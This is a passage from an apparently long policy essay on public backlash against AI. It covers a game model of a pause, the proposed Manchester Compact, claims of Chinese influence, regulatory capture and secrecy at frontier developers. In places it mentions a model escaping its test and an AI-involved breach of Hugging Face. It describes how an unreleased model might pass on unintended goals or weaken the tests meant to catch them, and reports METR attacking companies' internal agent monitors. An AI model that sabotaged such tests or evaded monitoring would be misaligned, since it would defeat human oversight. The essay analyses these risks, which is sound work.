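If two evenly matched states both pause, each wins half the time, so pausing is worth 0.5 to each. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82% when the technology is fairly predictable. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which beats 0.5 only if *C* is below about 1.6. Above that, neither gains by breaking a pause that the other keeps. But both states may also keep racing, because a state that pauses alone probably loses to a reckless rival. At even odds, pausing is the better choice whatever the other does only if *C* is above about 8.9.

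The paper's formulas also give results for a clear lead, defined here as one that lets the leader win 88% of the time if both states behave alike.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Evenly matched states | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
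| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

This gives the rival argument some support. When the states are evenly matched, both can end up racing at any cost up to 8.9, but when one has a clear lead, both race only at costs below 1.4. A backlash that used up the American lead would therefore make it easier to fall into a race. But at costs between 1.6 and 3.6, a narrower lead could help, because evenly matched states might agree to pause, while a state that was clearly behind would rather risk racing.

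Roussel and colleagues use the model to answer critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that warned a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." They show that a pause can serve a state's own interest once that state is worried enough about losing control, and they argue that this worry is growing. As evidence they cite polls, open letters and government action, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries, China among them, acknowledged catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Much of this evidence is dated, and their list also includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

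In the model, each government's choice depends on how bad it *believes* a catastrophe would be. The paper uses the same value, *C*, for both states, but a backlash in one country can change only that country's value. If American voters persuaded Washington that losing control of AI would be terrible while Beijing still thought it a modest risk, the United States would pause and China would race, as the rival argument predicts. When the United States is ahead, avoiding that outcome requires China to become more afraid. American anger about electricity bills won't have that effect, but an American government that was openly frightened of its own models might.

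The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, evenly matched states would need a *C* of about 2.9 before a mutual pause could hold. The model has only two players, who choose once. It treats each country as a single decision-maker, although the paper notes that American parties are also trying to win the next election. Two of the paper's seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

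### The Manchester Compact

A delay that applies equally to everyone leaves the lead unchanged, so *f* in the formula is 1. This is the attraction of an international agreement. Britain proposed one on November 30, 2026, when the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In it, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027.

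The proposed compact covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. These relate much more directly to the causes of catastrophe than an American county's ban on data centers does. But the compact wouldn't directly slow anyone down, and G20 declarations have no legal force. To change *f*, it would need a way to check that China and the United States were both complying, and Britain has not yet proposed one in any detail.

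Disclosure of incidents may be the most useful part. If Chinese officials read a full account of how an American model escaped its test, and American officials read the Chinese equivalent, both would have better grounds for the fear that the moratorium game requires. But companies and security agencies have strong reasons to leave out the most informative details.

Public opinion helped make such a proposal politically possible, but on domestic law Burnham also seems drawn to the argument about rivals. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by Business Quarter in December 2026, reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, a position that would leave no country to go first if all of them took it.

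### Whether foreign states promote the opposition

Some supporters of data centers go further and say that rivals are behind the backlash. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience in May that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money" (Brumfiel, 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). In June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee said there was "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were partly fueling it (Scott, 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*). Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media do run stories about American data centers and rising electricity bills, as Leamer notes, but American newspapers run them too.

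The best evidence of covert activity is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and produced comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for higher electricity costs. Fake accounts then posted this material on X with links to real news stories. The campaign got little genuine engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI has a strong interest in discrediting opponents of data centers, so its finding that the campaign failed is more credible than a finding of success would have been.

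X announced in August that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate (Walker 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). The committee's letter asking the FBI for a briefing cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, but that estimate is not evidence of who paid for the campaigns.

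The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a huge data center in Utah, who said he had found two "cells" there working for the Chinese government. He said one of them, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah, had received millions of dollars. Brumfiel checked its tax filings and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in every year of the past decade. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit.

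The blogger Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, went through the main reports of Chinese influence and found one channel that may have mattered slightly. A billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds small American activist groups such as CodePink. Some of these groups now campaign against data centers, and they helped many angry residents block one in one or two places. Masley thinks the total effect has been negligible.

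The scale of the opposition also points to domestic causes. A campaign that got almost no response can't explain a 12-point rise in opposition in four months, or hundreds of local groups in nearly every state. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in June that there were "legitimate questions about data centers" while accusing Beijing of exploiting them. China probably would like America to build more slowly, which is a reason to expect more such operations and some evidence that Beijing thinks China would gain from a delay, as the rival argument holds.

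## Whether regulation driven by backlash protects the largest AI developers

Much of the public's anger about AI is aimed at a few very large companies, but a backlash might accidentally help them, as it might help foreign rivals. Critics of regulation warn that the resulting laws would shield these companies from competition. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry, or its biggest members, bends rules meant to restrain it so that they benefit it instead. Capture could reduce the number of AI developers, which may or may not be dangerous, and could leave the rules weak, which probably would be dangerous.

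### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Complying with a safety law costs money, and much of the cost doesn't depend on company size. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the same duties recur, including writing and publishing a safety framework and assessing each model's risks. A company with 40 employees needs about as much legal work to write its first safety framework as one with 4,000.

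Suppose compliance costs any developer $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of three invented research budgets. In the third column, the law exempts companies that spend less than $300 million a year on research. In the last column, it also gives mid-sized companies lighter duties, which cost them $2 million.

| Yearly research budget | Law covers everyone | Small companies exempt | Lighter duties for the middle too |
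|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without an exemption, the small developer's burden is 200 times as heavy as the giant's. The exemption solves that, but the mid-sized company, which has the best chance of catching up with the giant, still carries 20 times the giant's burden. A company near the exemption threshold also has a reason to stay below it, or to sell itself to a larger company whose lawyers already handle compliance. Lighter duties for mid-sized companies would reduce their burden to four times the giant's.

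Even 2% is small next to the price of compute. A newcomer to frontier AI has to spend billions of dollars on chips, so another $10 million will rarely deter it. Fixed costs mostly hurt companies well below the frontier, which adapt existing models for hospitals or banks and don't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable ones.

### Whom the laws cover

The main American laws on frontier AI have thresholds for which developers they cover. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says most of its duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. For any company that large, a $10 million compliance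 bill would be less than 2% of revenue. New York's RAISE Act has a similar threshold. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Dario Amodei cites both laws as sparing smaller companies, and that startups dispute this.

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold came out of bargaining. An early California Assembly analysis describes amendments that added a $100 million threshold to spare startups, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. A later Assembly analysis lists further concessions to opponents. Legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Dropping the audits reduced the burden on the largest developers too.

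A revenue threshold can also miss a dangerous company, because sales are a poor guide to whether a company can keep control of its models. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, notes that a startup with ample funding but no sales could train frontier models and escape most duties. Its example is Safe Superintelligence, which it says was worth $32 billion at last report and had published almost nothing about its work.

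The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, is meant to close this gap by counting spending as well as revenue.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish transparency reports and report incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
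| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

According to the Canary post, the top group is roughly five companies. The bill's heaviest duties therefore fall on the companies that regulatory capture would supposedly protect.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, covers companies of nearly every size, so it gives an idea of what happens without such thresholds. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that a large set of websites used for jobs such as advertising and counting visitors, before and after that date. The websites cut back on suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became more concentrated and Google's and Facebook's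 shares grew. Most of the change faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

This mechanism differs from the one in the table because the websites made the choice, not the suppliers. A customer that fears a fine will tend to pick the supplier that looks safest, usually a big one, and exempting small suppliers from the law might not change that. A hospital choosing an AI model could behave the same way.

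Rules prompted by public anger may end up closer to the European law than to SB 53, because few legislators would want to defend exempting small chatbot companies from child-safety checks that apply to large ones.

### Rules that incumbents help to write

The largest developers can also shape a law's content, because they know the technology better than legislators do and have already written much of the material that laws refer to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that legislation increasingly relies on these documents to hold the companies accountable. A company that already has a framework can comply cheaply, and it chose most of the framework's commitments itself.

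In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal law within eight days of each other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for describing federal preemption in far more detail than how danger would be measured or which bodies would assess it, even though everything else depends on them.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, drew more anger. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that it required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have been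 required to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of allowing it. The draft also overrode state laws on frontier AI and gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators later. Hashim considers its provisions on security and on models that escape containment better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June proposal as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, quotes and rejects this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a draft shows what compromise it would accept. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised revisions after an outcry from safety advocates.

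This draft would have done little to keep small competitors out, since its audits would have been cheap for them too. Its main danger was that it would have been weak and hard to replace. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in California, where lawmakers removed the audits from SB 53 because the industry opposed them. When big companies help write a safety law, the result is probably more often a weak law than a barrier to newcomers, and a weak law is worse for catastrophic risk.

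But an incumbent's influence can also help a bill advance. In 2024 Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047, an earlier California bill, after legislators made changes that the company had helped to shape, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

### Scarce data centers

A data-center halt favors incumbents even without imposing compliance costs, because it raises the value of the data centers they already own. If a halt doubled the price of renting chips, a developer with $1 billion a year to spend on rented chips could afford half as many. A company that owned its data centers would keep all its chips and could rent out the spare ones for twice as much.

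Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would benefit most because they own huge data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, although long contracts would protect them for a while. Startups that rent by the month would suffer first. Local bans that exempt sites under 25 megawatts don't help them, because small developers mostly rent space in large data centers.

So far this effect must be slight. Local opposition at the 2026 rate delays frontier AI by weeks or months, and the price of renting one of Nvidia's advanced chips fell in November. A national halt would have a larger effect, which would also be harder to correct than a fixed cost because legislators can't exempt small developers from higher chip prices.

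### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

On November 30, 2026, the head of one of the largest developers asked Congress to regulate it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
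- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

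VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the wait at 60 to 90 days. They also report that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, responded by calling the plan obvious "regulatory capture," saying it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Whether Sacks is right depends on which developers the law covers. Anthropic's June framework, as Quartz (2026) describes it, covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if their developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. A firm that customizes small models for a law office would be exempt. Sacks had already attacked the compute threshold when the draft bill leaked, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7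 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). That would be true of a compute threshold alone, since chips get cheaper and more companies can afford to exceed it each year. If the bill kept the revenue and spending thresholds, most startups would stay exempt.

Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that compute thresholds will miss dangerous models. Algorithms keep improving, and at the rate Carlsmith cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth of that in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without crossing the threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, and the Canary post proposes the reverse. Because compute thresholds can cover too many harmless companies and still miss dangerous models, testing what a model can do would be a better trigger for the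 heavier duties, with compute used only to decide which models to test.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability is less likely to protect the largest developers, because they have more to lose in court than startups do, but it also gives startups less reason to be careful. Amodei wants both liability and government approval. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that complying with the new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling," leaving states free to go further. These positions clearly differ from the draft that Anthropic had circulated weeks earlier, which suggests that criticism can change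 an incumbent's position.

The limits on speed are harder to defend against the charge of capture than the testing costs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it wanted to help set. Slowing everyone equally preserves the leader's position. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's strategy of improving the industry by example works better when the company is ahead.

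The published principles require a waiting period for a model whose capabilities are "significantly greater," but they don't settle what it should be compared with. If it is compared with the best model anyone has, only the leader waits, and its rivals gain 60 to 90 days on it each time, so a law written this way would be a poor example of regulatory capture. If each company's model is compared with its own previous one, everyone waits and the ranking stays the same.

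### Evidence against capture

The largest developers have not all supported regulation, as we would expect if it simply protected them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman put $25 million into a campaign network that says regulation entrenches incumbents, while Anthropic gave $40 million to the other side (Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*). Regulatory capture is still possible, because the same network wants a single federal law that overrides state laws, and a weak one would suit large companies. Greg Brockman also signed a memo with Sam Altman on November 30 that called for shared limits on superintelligence.

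Anthropic has accepted some of the burdens of its own proposals. Stanton reports that it waits 14 days before using each new model for research on more capable ones, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January. These delays are voluntary and short, but a company that cared only about keeping competitors out would have no reason to accept them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that supporting regulation had already led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

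A broader version of the charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that talk of catastrophe works as advertising, because a product that could destroy civilization sounds powerful and therefore valuable. They argue that such talk also draws attention away from energy use, labor conditions and surveillance, and strengthens the case for licensing, compute thresholds and costly compliance requirements, which may favor established laboratories by keeping out smaller and open-source developers. They add that angry protest against "AI" in general reinforces the impression of power, because it treats many different technologies as one all-powerful thing.

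Luccioni and LaCroix make a conceptual argument and don't measure whether any rule made the industry more concentrated. They say the effect depends on how legislators design the rule, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act support this. They also say the main people warning of catastrophe are the heads, chief scientists and big investors of AI companies. That leaves out Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the companies stopped, and the employees who backed Sanders's ban. Even when the people giving a warning profit from it, the warning can be true. Luccioni and LaCroix are more persuasive about what should happen after an incident. They object that people discussed the Hugging Face breach as the odd behavior of an autonomous system, when it could have been treated as OpenAI's failure under ordinary cybersecurity and product safety law. On this point, these two critics of AI companies are close to Sacks.

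They also distinguish the backlash from the fear of catastrophe. Local anger about water and power mostly leads to building restrictions, which help whoever already owns data centers, while the licensing and testing rules come mainly from people worried about catastrophe. A backlash could still supply the votes for those rules, and companies would then have a strong interest in how legislators write them.

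### Whether fewer developers would be safer

It isn't obvious that concentration among AI developers raises the risk of catastrophe, though people who allege regulatory capture usually treat concentration as bad in itself. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With 20 developers, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 18%. With five, it is about 5%. Concentration would have to make each remaining company about four times as dangerous to cancel that reduction. Amodei reasons similarly when he warns that a single company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk.

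This calculation overstates the benefit. Fixed costs mostly drive out small companies, while the danger of losing control comes mainly from the most capable models, which only a handful of companies already build. The remaining companies would also use similar methods, so a flaw in a common training technique could affect all of them at once. The case for having fewer developers is stronger for misuse, in principle, but an American law that discouraged small open-weight developers would not remove the Chinese models that anyone can already download.

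Ease of inspection is a stronger reason to prefer a small number of companies. Few evaluators understand frontier models, and a new agency could place some inside five companies much more easily than inside fifty. The agency in the FRONTIER Act would start with no funding of its own, according to the Canary post, and only the top group's outside assessors would have to alert it to an imminent catastrophe.

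A few companies can also agree more quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Rivals that agree to hold back a product may also break competition law, so a binding slowdown probably needs the government's approval however few companies there are.

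The main drawback of concentrating AI development in fewer companies is that it also concentrates power. Someone planning to seize control of a country needs only one developer willing to supply the AI systems, and a willing one is easier to find when there are more developers. But having more developers also leaves more capable systems in the hands of people who might resist. If one company is far ahead of the rest, its head, or a president who controls that head, faces no opponent with comparable systems. State ownership would be the extreme case, because it would put the strongest systems and the police under the same authority.

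Concentration can also make a dangerous model harder to switch off. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days at first and then for 90, but a secretary would hesitate if banks, hospitals and the army all relied on it. The threat of suspension would be believable if customers could move to a competitor within a day. The best arrangement for preventing loss of control may therefore be a few closely inspected frontier developers that can replace one another. Heavy duties for the largest developers and light ones for smaller developers would fit that arrangement better than a rule that costs everyone the same or a halt that favors whoever built first.

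## Whether hostility drives frontier AI development out of public view

Inspecting a few developers closely works only if they let inspectors see what they are doing, and public anger may make them less willing to do so. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a post that mostly welcomes the anger, concedes that public hostility could push AI companies "underground."

Suppose a developer publishes a test in which its model deceived the testers. Opponents cite the test in lawsuits, at planning hearings and in campaign ads, while a rival that published nothing escapes attention. The developer will probably publish less next time. It may also keep its strongest models for its own staff, buy land through companies nobody recognizes, and limit what employees can tell outsiders. Regulators and independent researchers would then learn about a dangerous model months after the company did, with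 less time to act.

AI companies already do all of these things to some degree, but it is much less clear that public hostility is the reason.

### How an unreleased model can be dangerous

Even if a company never releases a model to the public, the model can do much of the work on its successor, including writing the training software, choosing the training data and running many of the safety tests. If the model has a goal its developers didn't intend, it could pass that goal on through the data or weaken the tests that would reveal it. The staff may not notice, because they rely on the same model to summarize its work.

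METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argued in January 2025 that testing before public release does not adequately manage AI risk, according to the list of posts in its *Updates*. In early 2026 it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its staff also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from another nonprofit. They found new weaknesses in both systems.

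Outsiders who see only released models can also misjudge how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford as observing that the recent acceleration shows up only in data that include companies' internal models. If the head of a company has a model far stronger than anyone else's, people who might resist a seizure of power can't prepare unless they know the model exists.

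Withholding a model reduces misuse, since strangers can't ask it for help with a virus. Preventing misuse was the obvious reason for Anthropic to hold back the model that found old security flaws in April 2026. No company has said that it withheld a model because of public anger, though few would admit doing so. Companies also need the income from releases, so they would keep their best models private for long only if hostility cut sales sharply or made releases legally risky.

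### Evidence that could separate the causes

Developers would keep secrets even without public hostility, because rivals copy methods and criminals look for ways around safeguards. Evaluators keep secrets too, because companies wouldn't give them access otherwise. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The caution is reasonable, since attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its computer systems.

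If public hostility makes AI developers more secretive, secrecy should increase after hostility does, and most where hostility is strongest. The available evidence on timing doesn't fit this well. The average score Stanford researchers gave AI developers for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, before most of the rise in opposition to data centers. However, the researchers changed their scoring criteria between the two years.

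If a company hides an embarrassing result that would be useless to rivals, that suggests it is worried about the public, since a company worried about rivals would hide its methods but could publish the result. Hiding secrets from a regulator that can protect them suggests that the company fears punishment, which gives it most reason to keep them from the regulator. A company that fears only competition should be willing to share them.

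### Data centers without a named owner

Companies concealed data-center projects long before the current backlash. In 2018 officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for an unknown company called Sharka, which turned out to be Google. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret, and Google helped pay for the lawsuit. The city gave up a year later, and its records showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water.

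Local officials often sign confidentiality agreements before they learn who is buying land for a data center. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centers. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. If landowners know that Google is the buyer, they will ask for more money, and rivals can work out where Google is expanding. But the more a developer expects residents to object, the more it gains by securing approvals before they can organize.

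Secrecy can also cause hostility. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, signed confidentiality agreements for a data center called Project Blue, and in July 2025 reporters identified Amazon as the intended user. Residents objected to the secrecy and to the project's demand for water and power, and the Tucson city council unanimously rejected the project the next month. Legislators in several states have since proposed limits on such agreements.

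Secrecy about who owns a data center matters less for catastrophic risk than secrecy about models. Nobody can hide a campus that uses a gigawatt of power, so a false name conceals only its owner, and only for some months. But outsiders need to know the owner to estimate how much compute each developer has, and any agreement to limit training would depend on those estimates.

### Anthropic's redactions

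METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up a developer's own research. Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

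Anthropic and METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

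In late November a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the material was commercially sensitive and that the company couldn't give the committee the full report. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

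Anthropic's redactions are better explained by competition than by fear of the public. It let METR publish the alarming conclusion but removed technical detail, whereas a company afraid of public anger would have done the opposite. Its reason for refusing the committee is less clear. The members aren't competitors, but Parliament may not be able to protect the information that rivals most want.

Redactions mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Hostility was rising as redactions came to matter more, but METR also saw much more sensitive data in the autumn, including how Anthropic divides its compute, so the extra secrecy may have come with the extra access.

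Anthropic's August risk report is a better candidate for secrecy caused by fear of public reaction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. A rival would learn almost nothing from that last caveat, so competition is a poor explanation for leaving it out. The company may have feared headlines, been reluctant to suggest that it had reached a limit in its own safety policy, or just been summarizing.

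The omission did harm either way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but suggests those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders did not learn this until November.

Anthropic's experience also gives other companies a reason to share less, since a company that had turned METR away would have had no redactions to explain. Anthropic gave METR access that METR called unprecedented, then faced questions from Parliament and a call for Congress to subpoena it. Mowshowitz supports the subpoena but praises Anthropic for allowing the study.

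### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public around October 1, 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) gives the company's first account, and Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' later statements. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It didn't say what the information was.

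The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

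Without knowing what they shared, we can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting trade secrets, its reputation or neither. Neither side blamed public hostility. METR was not a rival, which counts against a purely competitive motive in Korbak's case, but Balesni's work did involve rivals. Evaluators learn a great deal from what employees volunteer, and employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will probably volunteer less, whatever OpenAI's motive. OpenAI didn't shut outsiders out altogether, and on October 22 METR published the results of its attack on the company's monitoring system.

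### Monitoring of activists at Anthropic

Public hostility more directly affects how companies guard their staff. Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He calls the approach "pre-crime," which is not the company's term, and Anthropic didn't answer his request for comment.

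The company's own statements elsewhere confirm part of the account. In a July statement to The Wall Street Journal, it described a "person-of-interest process" that tracks people's worrying behavior to spot escalation early. Its advertisement for a job investigating threats to its employees listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime. On a podcast in 2025, a security manager said a contractor had warned the company an hour ahead that a protest would start early, so that an executive could enter a hotel by another door. Another spoke of making threat management "proactive and predictive."

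Monitoring a public protest to keep someone away from it is ordinary security work, and threats against AI executives are real. Listing activism alongside terrorism is more worrying, because most activists threaten nobody. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) cites a legal expert who expects AI companies to feel more pressure to over-report people to the police as the companies become more hated. In one case, Anthropic reported a man who had told its chatbot Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei in his sights. Anthropic then refused to show the police the messages. The man told a newspaper he had been joking.

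None of this hides a model from regulators. Monitoring critics could still reduce what outsiders learn if it made employees afraid to meet them, but nobody has reported that happening. Anthropic was already monitoring protests before the backlash of 2026, so hostility probably expanded the practice rather than starting it.

### Pressure that brings secrets out

Hostility also makes secrets harder to keep, because it encourages insiders to speak and gives journalists an audience for what they find. Newspapers uncovered Google's water use and Amazon's plans near Tucson because residents cared about both. Reporters broke the story of the OpenAI dismissals, and the researchers then argued their case in public.

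The Hugging Face breach led to more disclosure, though it might have been a reason for silence. OpenAI revealed it in July, when polls had already turned against the industry. METR published a detailed report in late August, and its president gave the Senate written testimony about the breach a month later. OpenAI may have had little choice, because it couldn't count on the company it had broken into to stay quiet. The risk that someone else will reveal an incident is a more dependable reason for openness than goodwill.

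Hostility therefore raises both the cost of disclosing a secret and the chance that it comes out anyway. Suppose disclosure costs a company *D* in lawsuits, lost permits and bad publicity. If the company hides the secret, there is a probability *q* that it comes out anyway, in which case the company also pays an extra penalty *F* for having hidden it. Hiding costs *q*(*D* + *F*) on average, so a company that cares only about money will disclose if *F* is greater than *D*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

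| Chance that the secret comes out | Penalty for hiding needed to make disclosure cheaper |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the cost of admitting it |
| 20% | 4 times |
| 50% | Equal to it |
| 80% | A quarter of it |

Suppose admitting a secret would cost a company $100 million, and the secret has a 20% chance of coming out if the company hides it. If it comes out, the company bears the same $100 million plus a penalty for hiding it. That penalty must exceed $400 million for admission to be cheaper on average. If hostility doubles both the cost of admission and the chance of exposure, the necessary penalty falls to $300 million. If the cost doubles but the chance rises only to 25%, the necessary penalty rises to $600 million. Hostility is therefore more likely to produce openness where leaks are common than where only a few loyal people know the secret.

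### Laws that reward openness

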